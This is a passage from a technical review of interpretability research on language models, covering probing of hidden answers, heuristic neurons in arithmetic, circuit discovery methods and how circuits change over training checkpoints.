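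These probes avoid the usual confusion between what a model computed and what it should have computed. The models always got the sums right, so the two labels for the sum were identical. Their errors were in the verdict, which had a separate label.

The researchers took the state of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's residual stream in layer 22, at the first digit of the stated result, and added it to the stream in layer 1, at the second digit. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, and every sum was between 10 and 19, so at the first digit the model predicts the digit that should come next, such as 3 for 5 + 8. Adding this state makes the prediction available in an early layer at the second digit, where the solution wrongly states 6. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points and did not fall much on errors in the equation only. Similar changes helped Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini considerably,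 and Llama less.

This is much better evidence than the probes alone, because the late state changed the verdict in the right direction. A stricter test would insert the state from a problem with a different sum. If the model compares the inserted sum with the stated one, it should reject a correct solution.

Timing may not be the whole explanation. The sum was partly readable in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini and Qwen-2.5-Math. Phi-3-Mini detected the most repeated errors, as the timing explanation predicts, but Qwen-2.5-Math detected the fewest.

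### Does a readable answer mean that the model knows it?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the quantity the researcher is looking for, or be flexible enough to succeed even when the activations don't contain that information. To detect excessive flexibility, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which the researcher gives each word a random but fixed label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe also does well on random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

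A probe trained to predict a sum might do the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where they could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes at that layer still couldn't predict the sum, so having the inputs was not enough. But the probes had only 560 training examples from which to learn addition, and later layers may store the inputs in a form that is easier for a probe to use. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the right answer rather than read a clean copy of it.

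The information may also be visible in the output logits without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "YES" every time, scoring 50% because half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. A probe on its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

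The logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" achieved the same ranking 89% of the time. The model always preferred "YES", but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. When Villuri and colleagues accepted "YES" only if its lead exceeded a fixed threshold of about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was a bias towards one answer. Similarly, the right digit in Gemma's additions may often have had the second-highest logit.

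A larger Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters got 82 of the 1,200 trials wrong, and a probe gave the right verdict on 52 of these (63.4%). With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 74%, so the probe was probably better than chance, but not by much. Overall, the probe was right on 95.0% of trials and the model on 93.2%. These figures imply that the probe was wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right.

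Villuri and colleagues also removed the premises from the prompt. A new probe still ranked the conclusions correctly 82% of the time, so part of the signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion reordered the same words, for example by swapping who did what to whom. In those cases, accuracy was 92% with the premises and 59% without them. This drop is the better evidence that the model had partly worked out the logic.

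Some studies train probes to predict whether the model's answer is correct, rather than the answer itself. Such a probe may only detect which questions are difficult. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's successes from the activations of another model that had read the same question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own, largely because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

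*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise found that activations from early in a model's reasoning add little beyond question difficulty for predicting success across questions. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty cannot do. Sun and colleagues' error detectors probably do not rely on a simple measure of difficulty, because they performed near chance in early layers where probes could already read the two numbers.

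### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that passes these controls may detect information that later layers do not use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers should say a model encodes something only after showing that the model uses it. By this standard, it is hard to show that a model encodes the right answer when its output is wrong, because the wrong output is already evidence that the model did not fully use that answer.

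*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the network's state that represent the objects changed the model's answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. By the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer. A researcher who looked for the mechanism where the probe was most accurate would therefore have chosen the wrong layer.

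Examining a probe's weights doesn't solve this problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily those that affected the model's behaviour, and the researchers had to ablate features to find the ones that did.

To study the word-retrieval errors, Karim and colleagues patched activations from a successful run into a failed one. Late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late MLPs pushed towards the wrong one. These results locate a conflict inside the network and are more informative about the error than the probe's 74%. Karim and colleagues also repeated the assignment every 128 tokens, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on one task from 0 to 399 out of 400. But the repetition gave the model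 a fresh copy of the word nearby, so the higher score doesn't show that the model could have used the information the probe found.

Park and colleagues moved Llama's activations so that a probe for the model's choice would give the same result as a probe for the right option. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%. The intervention changed the output, but it may have created a connection that the model does not normally have, as other interventions on learned subspaces may. A probe that had learned only patterns specific to the test could raise the score in the same way.

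Another approach is to label activations by their effect on the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a run where the model reasons step by step and patches them, one at a time, into a run where it answers immediately. The label records whether the patch produced the right answer, which it did for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe trained on these labels predicts whether an activation can correct the model, which a probe trained on right answers can't show.

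## How does a mixture of heuristics appear to these methods?

When a model combines many heuristics, a method that looks for one mechanism per task tends to find either a very large circuit or a small one that leaves out much of what the model does on a given prompt. Two detailed studies, one of arithmetic and one of closing parentheses in computer code, help explain why.

### Arithmetic as a sum of small rules

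Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism language models use for arithmetic a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama3-8B in most detail and repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt consisted of two numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, with no instructions or worked examples.

In Llama3-8B, the first MLP adds details about each number, such as whether it ends in 8. Three attention heads then copy information to the end of the prompt, one each from the first number, the operator and the second number. MLPs in the second half of the network use this information to produce the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20. The circuit's average faithfulness of 0.96 applies only to prompts the model answers correctly.

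Only 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs, about 1.5% of the total, were needed for high faithfulness. A neuron's activation depends on the prompt, but the direction in which it writes is fixed, so it always affects the same tokens. If aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on prompt x, and vᵢ(t) is the effect of its output direction on the logit of token t, the neurons' direct contribution to that logit is roughly

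Σ aᵢ(x) vᵢ(t)

Some neurons respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder after division, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. To match a neuron to a heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues listed the prompts that the heuristic should cover and compared them with an equally long list of the prompts that activated the neuron most. For neurons that directly promote answers, they also considered how much the neuron raised the right answer's logit. They required an overlap of at least 60%, and 91% of the most important neurons matched at least one heuristic. The 91% figure depends on that threshold and on the long list of candidate heuristics. A neuron can match a heuristic while missing up to 40% of the prompts that the heuristic should cover.

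The table shows how three such rules could solve 226 − 68 if each added 1 to the logits of the numbers it favours.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | 5 in the tens place | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| 157 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 2 |

The number 158 has the highest total, although no single rule identifies it. If the neuron for the tens place failed to respond, 158 would tie with 168 and 178, and a small influence from elsewhere could decide the answer.

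To test whether the heuristics affect the output, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons assigned to one heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that the heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. (The paper gives 95% as the starting accuracy even though it describes the prompts as correctly completed, which should make it 100%.)

Most answers did not change when a single heuristic was ablated, because other heuristics still supported them and because some neurons did not respond to every prompt their heuristic covers. Ablating neurons from several of the heuristics that apply to a prompt reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer brought it close to zero. A researcher who ablates one heuristic at a time can therefore underestimate how much the model relies on heuristics as a group.

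The heuristics also seem to stay the same when a problem is written differently. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares problems written in digits, words and code in three Llama models and finds that neurons shared across these forms mostly keep the same type of heuristic, although agreement is lower for division.

### Why the bag of heuristics fails

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for Llama3-8B's mistakes. The model might have too few heuristics for some prompts, or its heuristics might give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered wrongly. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the wrongly answered prompts, which counts against the first explanation. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on those prompts, so the researchers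 favour the second.

This is weak evidence, because the difference was slight and the sample small. The comparison also leaves out the support for wrong answers. The model fails to answer 158 only if another number has a higher logit, which could happen even if the support for 158 is as strong as usual. A better test would measure how much each neuron contributes to the logit difference between the right answer and the answer the model gave.

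Less is known about the less competent models. Pythia-6.9B answered only 43% of the prompts correctly and GPT-J 37%. On subtraction, they scored 4% and 9%. The researchers looked for circuits using only correctly answered prompts, so their account of subtraction in these two models is based on a very small part of the models' behaviour.

### Reliable and unreliable components

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) looked at support for both right and wrong answers. It tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on unfinished Python code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing parentheses. Every model has a single token for each run of one, two, three or four closing parentheses, so the main difficulty is choosing among these four tokens. The models were almost perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses. When it was four, CodeLlama-7b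 scored 87%, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0%.

Rai and colleagues converted each component's output directly into logits to find out which token it supports. They counted the component as correct on a prompt if it gave the right token the highest logit of the four. A component that always favours a single closing parenthesis would be correct on every prompt where that is the right answer, so the researchers looked for components that were at least 70% accurate on several kinds of prompt.

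Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy on one kind of prompt, six on two kinds, and only one on all four. That head was almost 100% accurate on every kind, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison probably favours the head, which only had to rank four tokens, but it suggests that other components sometimes override a reliable one.

Most components that supported the right token also supported wrong ones. One neuron in CodeLlama favours a single closing parenthesis when its activation is negative and both three and four when it is positive, so other components are needed to distinguish three from four.

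Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on prompts that needed three or four parentheses. With 60 amplified heads, every model reached about 100% on all four kinds of prompt, except for GPT-2 small on prompts that needed four. Accuracy on the easier prompts stayed high, so the intervention didn't simply make the models write more parentheses.

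This is good evidence that most of the failing models contained components that could identify the right answer. It is weaker evidence that unreliable components caused the failures, because doubling the output of a reliable head could change the answer whatever the cause. Removing the unreliable components would be a more direct test, and doing so did raise accuracy in the four-layer model for the Python documentation task.

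Amplification was less effective for arithmetic. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but Llama3-8B's accuracy on addition rose only from 82% to 84%. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition, perhaps because it has no reliable heads for that task.

### Why one circuit blurs a mixture

If a model follows a single algorithm, each part should have a clear effect on almost every prompt. A search that ranks components by their average effect and keeps the highest-ranked ones can then find most of the mechanism. This works less well for a mixture of heuristics, because its effects are spread over many components. If 40 heuristics each add 0.1 to a margin of 4, each accounts for 2.5% of it, which is easy to mistake for noise. A circuit limited to ten of them would recover a quarter of the margin.

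Averaging over prompts hides components that matter on only some prompts. Suppose two general components each add 0.2 to the margin on every prompt, and ten specialized components each add 1.0 on a different tenth of the prompts. The margin is always 1.4, and a single specialized component supplies 1.0 of it. But each specialized component's average effect is only 0.1, so the two general components rank highest. A circuit of those two recovers 29% of the margin. A complete circuit needs all 12 components, although the model uses only three on any one prompt.

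A circuit search can also miss components that can replace one another. In Pythia-6.9B, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and amplifying either set raised accuracy to about 100%. If such sets can also replace each other without amplification, ablating one may have little effect while the other remains. A search might then keep only one set, and the resulting circuit could score high on faithfulness but omit half of the mechanism.

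Rai and colleagues also searched for circuits by patching. They kept every MLP and added attention heads until faithfulness reached at least 0.9, counting a head separately at each token position. The table gives each model's accuracy, with the number of heads in its circuit in brackets.

| Model | Two parentheses | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100% (1) | 49% (1,264) | 0% (none) |
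| GPT-2 medium | 100% (11) | 93% (3,454) | 0% (none) |
| GPT-2 large | 100% (4,902) | 88% (6,748) | 0% (none) |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% (8,179) | 0% (none) | 0% (none) |
| Llama2-7b | 100% (24) | 100% (50) | 1% (none) |
| CodeLlama-7b | 100% (23) | 98% (5) | 87% (152) |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% (5) | 100% (146) | 83% (157) |

Circuits were often larger where models made more mistakes, but accuracy doesn't fully explain their size. GPT-2 large always closed two parentheses correctly, yet its circuit for doing so has 4,902 heads. A circuit of that size gives little insight into how the model works.

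"None" means that the researchers did not report a circuit. They could not use patching where accuracy was zero, because the method needs a correct answer to disrupt. But amplifying only five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three parentheses to 100%, so the model had useful components for that task even though the researchers reported no circuit.

Amplifying a head can reduce accuracy even if the head matters in a circuit. GPT-2 medium reached about 100% accuracy on four parentheses when Rai and colleagues amplified ten reliable heads. When they also amplified five heads that the circuit search had found at earlier token positions, accuracy fell to 4%. These five heads probably prepare information for later components, and it may be useful only at its normal strength.

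### Circuits for single prompts

Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt avoids averaging over prompts on which the model uses different rules. Franco and colleagues do this with ACC++, which works backwards from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head in the trace, it identifies the signals that made the head attend to a particular word. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along a direction the head reads. The method needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

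On IOI, the circuits for GPT-2 small fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening pair. A head that copies names received very different signals in the two groups. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the right name comes second, the signals marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name came first, the head relied on more general cues about repeated or parallel structures.

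A circuit that lists only heads and MLPs would not show this difference, because it would include the same name-copying head in both cases. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. By their statistical test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. They also traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, so they did not examine whether a cue such as "second item" leads to mistakes on other prompts.

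Circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits for common and rare words looked different but were largely interchangeable. To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorized pairing of words. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components.

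In those six models, the circuits for the two rules differed in structure and function, so the tests could detect two mechanisms when they existed. Testing each circuit on the prompts used to find the other is therefore a useful check before concluding that a model has two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for differences inside components, where two heuristics could use different neurons of the same MLP.

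### How much recurs from prompt to prompt?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured consistency across prompts in five models and six tasks, including addition, IOI and the ARC science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects as that prompt's circuit. They then built a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit.

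They repeated the analysis with individual neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs, and with two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). They also measured specificity, which is how much further accuracy on a task falls when they ablate that task's circuit than when they ablate another task's.

| | Heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
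| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Prompts from the same task mostly used the same heads and MLPs, but so did prompts from different tasks. Ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, were in the circuits for all six tasks. High reuse of heads and MLPs is therefore weak evidence that a model solves every prompt of a task in the same way.

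Neurons were much more specific to a task, but few recurred across prompts. A bag of heuristics could produce this pattern, since two additions might pass through the same MLP while activating neurons for different ranges and digits. But science questions would also activate different neurons if they required different facts, so low reuse doesn't by itself show that a model relies on heuristics.

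The low percentages for neurons partly reflect the size of the circuits. These models have about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons, so a circuit containing 10% of them has roughly 23,000 to 35,000. At 3.9% reuse, around 900 to 1,400 neurons in a typical prompt's circuit belong to the task circuit. That is not far below the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues needed for one arithmetic operator in Llama3-8B, so the two findings are compatible. Many of the other neurons in each prompt's circuit may have little effect.

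Some of the variation may also come from the methods. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLPs, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Li and Subramani's preliminary results for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were close to those for neurons, so breaking activations into more interpretable parts did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific.

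### Are heuristics the final description?

Researchers disagree about whether the rules assigned to individual neurons are the whole mechanism or pieces of a more general one. The best evidence for a general mechanism comes from addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number a approximately as a combination of

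a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places a number on a circle, and the position repeats every T numbers. Together with the straight-line term a, the circles form a shape like a helix. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle, which researchers call the Clock algorithm. For 17 + 25, the circle with period 10 gives 7 + 5 = 12, which is the same position as 2, so the answer ends in 2. The circle with period 100 gives 42.

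Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by replacing GPT-J's internal state for the first number with the best-fitting helix. In the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real state and 3.1 for a polynomial. They also found that attention heads bring the two numbers to the end of the prompt, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits.

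This account is incomplete because the researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the angles. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they suggest that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that model uses. A helix was also a poorer description than principal components when GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5.

GPT-J answered 19.5% of the additions wrongly. When the wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers that are 10 away from the right answer also get strong support. They first suspected that the model failed to carry, but sums that require a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the rest.

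The heuristic account can explain the same errors. In the example of 226 − 68, the rule for the last digit supports 158, 168 and 178, so the three tie when the rule for the tens place fails. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could also be described as reading the circle with period 10. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that process numbers digit by digit, but its only evidence is a small exploratory analysis.

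A mathematical argument shows that many imprecise neurons can carry out an exact procedure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses small networks that add numbers x and y in a system that wraps around. In a simplified version of such a network, a neuron's contribution to the logit of a possible answer j is proportional to

cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)

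where ω is the neuron's frequency and φ its phase. The first term is largest when j is the right answer. The other two add errors that depend on φ, but they cancel out if the network has enough neurons with evenly spread phases. The neurons then act like voters who are individually unreliable but correct as a group. A researcher who looked at them one at a time might see only a collection of heuristics.

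*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides evidence of similar organization in a Llama model trained on ordinary text. Ablating 28 neurons in one MLP reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fell into groups, each of which read and wrote patterns with a single period. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for calculations with months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, which suggests that the model reuses one method for addition rather than applying separate rules for each task.

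Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism, because they also found many other kinds of rule and studied all four operators. The two groups also tested GPT-J under different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told the model to output only a number, and it got 80.5% of additions right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave no instruction, and it got 23% right. The model's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so a method that works below 100 may not extend to larger numbers.

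A model can also combine heuristics with exact computation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which explanations best predict models' answers and how they respond to interventions. It favours heuristics, but acknowledges that its methods cannot rule out exact computation in the same model.

The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* makes the strongest claim, that heuristics usefully describe everything a neural network computes, including any search or planning. It concedes that some versions of this claim are unfalsifiable, because anything can be broken down into enough small rules. It also warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers will find more evidence for them whether or not they are the whole explanation.

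A more useful test is whether a description predicts the model's answers on new problems, including its mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) argues that periodic representations are not enough to show that a model follows a general rule. In a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic, the last digits of the two numbers could be read from the activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. The paper concludes that training can teach a model useful patterns among the numbers it has seen without teaching it a procedure that works on other numbers.

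## Do the same circuits operate while a model is still learning the task?

Models seem to use the same algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) from soon after they learn the task until the end of training, although the attention heads that carry it out change. Researchers know much less about the learning period, because several of the main studies analyze the model only once it performs well.

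The evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers can use them to study a model that has only partly learned a task. A weak model and a strong one usually differ in size or training data as well as accuracy, whereas two checkpoints of one model differ only in how far training has progressed.

### IOI across checkpoints

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia, a family of models with 154 public checkpoints for each size, covering 300 billion tokens of training text. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG at every checkpoint to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks. One of the tasks was IOI, which they measured by the average margin on 70 prompts.

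Individual attention heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Performance did not fall, because other heads took over.

To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training. It has the same main steps as in GPT-2 small, but the heads that lower a name's logit help Pythia, because they mainly lower the wrong name. For each step, the researchers then calculated

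importance = (effect of ablating the step's heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could influence the next step)

where both effects are changes in the margin. Once the circuit had formed, importance stayed roughly constant in every model they tested. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that determine the output.

This is good evidence that the algorithm persists when the heads that carry it out change, but it is little evidence of how a model behaves while learning. Tigges and colleagues calculated importance only at checkpoints where every type of head in the algorithm was already present, so their test could not have revealed whether a model had solved some prompts in another way before that. They also counted a head only if ablating it lowered the margin, which excludes heads that push towards the wrong name. They left out the smallest model, which never learned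 IOI, and describe circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance as "generally not meaningful".

The learning period is also short. Name-copying heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Pythia's checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart at that stage, so only about four of the 154 fall in this period. For the larger models, the researchers tested only a third of the checkpoints. They therefore took nearly all of their measurements on models that had already learned the task.

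The measure could work even when the model is less competent. Suppose that ablating the name-copying heads removes 0.3 of a total effect of 0.4 at an early checkpoint, and 3.0 of 4.0 at a later one. The heads' importance is 75% both times, which would suggest that the same mechanism was already working weakly at the early checkpoint. But a model with so small a margin would probably get many prompts wrong, and the measure does not show what produced the wrong answers.

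### Arithmetic after step 23,000

Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether Pythia-6.9B uses the bag of heuristics for arithmetic throughout training or first uses a different mechanism. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000. By step 23,000, the model had been trained on about 48 billion tokens, or 16% of its training text.

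Neurons took on their final heuristics gradually. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness with all of its heuristic neurons, then with only those that already had their final heuristic. On average across checkpoints, the second group supplied 79% of the heuristic neurons' contribution to faithfulness. This share must approach 100% near the end of training, when the two groups become the same, so it was probably below 79% at the earliest checkpoints.

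At every checkpoint, ablating 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to a prompt brought accuracy close to zero. Ablating randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less. This is evidence against a competing mechanism, but only for prompts the model answered correctly, because the researchers tested only those, sampling 50 per operator at each checkpoint.

Even the finished model answers only 43% of the prompts correctly, so "good performance" is relative here. The study covers a partly competent model but discards its errors. The filter also selects different prompts as accuracy changes. If a model solved 20% of additions at one checkpoint and 40% at a later one, the first sample would contain only the additions it learned earliest. A mechanism could then look stable because the early sample excluded the prompts where the model had not yet learned to use it.

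The heuristics that neurons later lost, which supplied the other 21%, may be the most informative about errors. Some may have been unreliable rules whose loss raised accuracy. Others may have moved to different neurons, as name-copying moved between heads. Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring how much each lost heuristic contributed to the model's wrong answers at the time.

Researchers could also look for heuristics before step 23,000. Matching a neuron to a heuristic does not require the model to answer correctly, so this could show whether the individual heuristics exist before the model can combine them into correct answers.

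### Circuits at chance accuracy

Li and Subramani applied circuit methods to a model before it could do most of their tasks. They used ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, eight from its main training on about 4 trillion tokens and two from a final stage on 51 billion tokens of selected data. They measured reuse on 500 prompts per task, counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of the prompts' circuits. Their main results for finished models used a 50% threshold.

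Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI, 7% to 19% on addition, and at most 15% on the science and multiple-choice questions.

The model's accuracy on addition, science and multiple-choice questions stayed near chance for most of the main training, so the decline on those tasks can hardly reflect a change from one mechanism for solving each task to several. The method keeps the top 10% of components for each prompt, whatever the model's accuracy. Early in training, the same few components may rank highest on every prompt because the rest of the network has developed so little.

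Accuracy rose sharply only in the final stage, from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on the easier science questions, and from 38% to 98% on the multiple-choice task. Reuse on the multiple-choice task also rose, to 30–33%, but it had been higher early in training, when the model could not do the task, so a consistent circuit is not evidence that a model can do the task.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the circuits mattered by comparing the damage from ablating a task's circuit with that from ablating a random set of components of the same size. This test reveals little when a model is near chance, because there is almost no accuracy to lose. IOI was the clearest exception. From 9 billion tokens onwards, ablating the circuit built from the top 30% of components for each prompt did more damage than the random ablation, by 50% to 70% of the model's original accuracy. The timing is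 close to that of the name-copying heads in Pythia.

After the final stage, the difference fell to 9–13%. The mechanism may have spread to other components, or the random ablations may have become more harmful, since removing a few components from such a small model can substantially reduce accuracy. Either way, the stability found in Pythia may not hold when the training data changes.

### Early induction heads

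Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, these heads attend to B and raise its logit. They also help detect the repeated name in IOI. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads at up to ten checkpoints in each of three models with about a billion active parameters.

Xu's search selects heads by their attention, so it does not depend on the model giving right answers. It uses sequences of random tokens with one repeated pattern, and selects every head that gives B at least 50 times the attention B would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The table shows when two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit first passed this test, and how much the first circuit found in each model overlapped with the final one. Overlap is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of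 them.

| Model | Tokens until two-thirds of final heads appeared | Share of training | Overlap of first and final circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 41 billion | 0.8% | 0.29 |

Most of the final heads appear early, but in Pythia and OLMoE the search also finds early heads that later lose the pattern. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from more than 150 times the level expected if attention were spread evenly to three times or less. These results are based on only three or four heads in each final circuit and one training run per model.

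A head can lose the attention pattern and still be part of the mechanism. When Xu ablated three Pythia heads soon after they formed, accuracy on the random sequences fell by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, these heads had lost the pattern, and ablating them made almost no difference. But ablating one OLMoE head that had also lost the pattern still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. That head had begun attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is another step in the same mechanism.

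The models' accuracy on these sequences was only about 4–5% at the end of training. It must have been higher when the circuits formed, because ablation at that point lowered it by about 10 points in both Pythia and OLMoE. Xu's search doesn't assume that the model succeeds, but the ablations measure only how many correct answers are lost, so they can't show what the same heads contribute to the far more common errors.

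### Do wrong preferences form as early as right ones?

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) present behavioural evidence that the same circuits operate while a model is still learning the task. They trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words and tested it on 67 types of grammatical contrast. Each type had 1,000 pairs of sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence per pair. They compared the sentences' perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the words higher probabilities. They then sorted the contrasts by the model's average preference in the first and last 30% of checkpoints.

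| Preference early in training | Preference late in training | Contrasts | Average step of the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 | 7,351 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 5,542 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 | 20,367 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | – |

Over the 30,800 training steps, the timing of the largest shift did not differ significantly between contrasts the model got right throughout and those it got wrong throughout. The sorting partly explains this similarity, because a contrast could enter either group only if the model's preference had the same direction early in training as later. It is more informative that no contrast went from right to wrong, since the sorting did not prevent that.

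The averages can also hide correct answers. Manna and colleagues compared the total perplexity of the grammatical sentences with that of the ungrammatical ones. Suppose the grammatical sentence scores 50 and the ungrammatical one 60 in nine pairs, but they score 1,000 and 500 in a tenth. The model is right on nine of the ten pairs, but the totals are 1,450 and 1,040, so the contrast counts as wrong.

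The researchers suggest that the early preferences come from how often neighbouring words occur together. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English, so a model that considered only neighbouring words would prefer the ungrammatical sentence. The researchers judged that this explanation could be fairly tested on 14 of the persistently wrong contrasts and 30 of the persistently right ones, and it fitted 12 of the 14 and all 30. They made these judgements by inspection, already knowing the model's preferences, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

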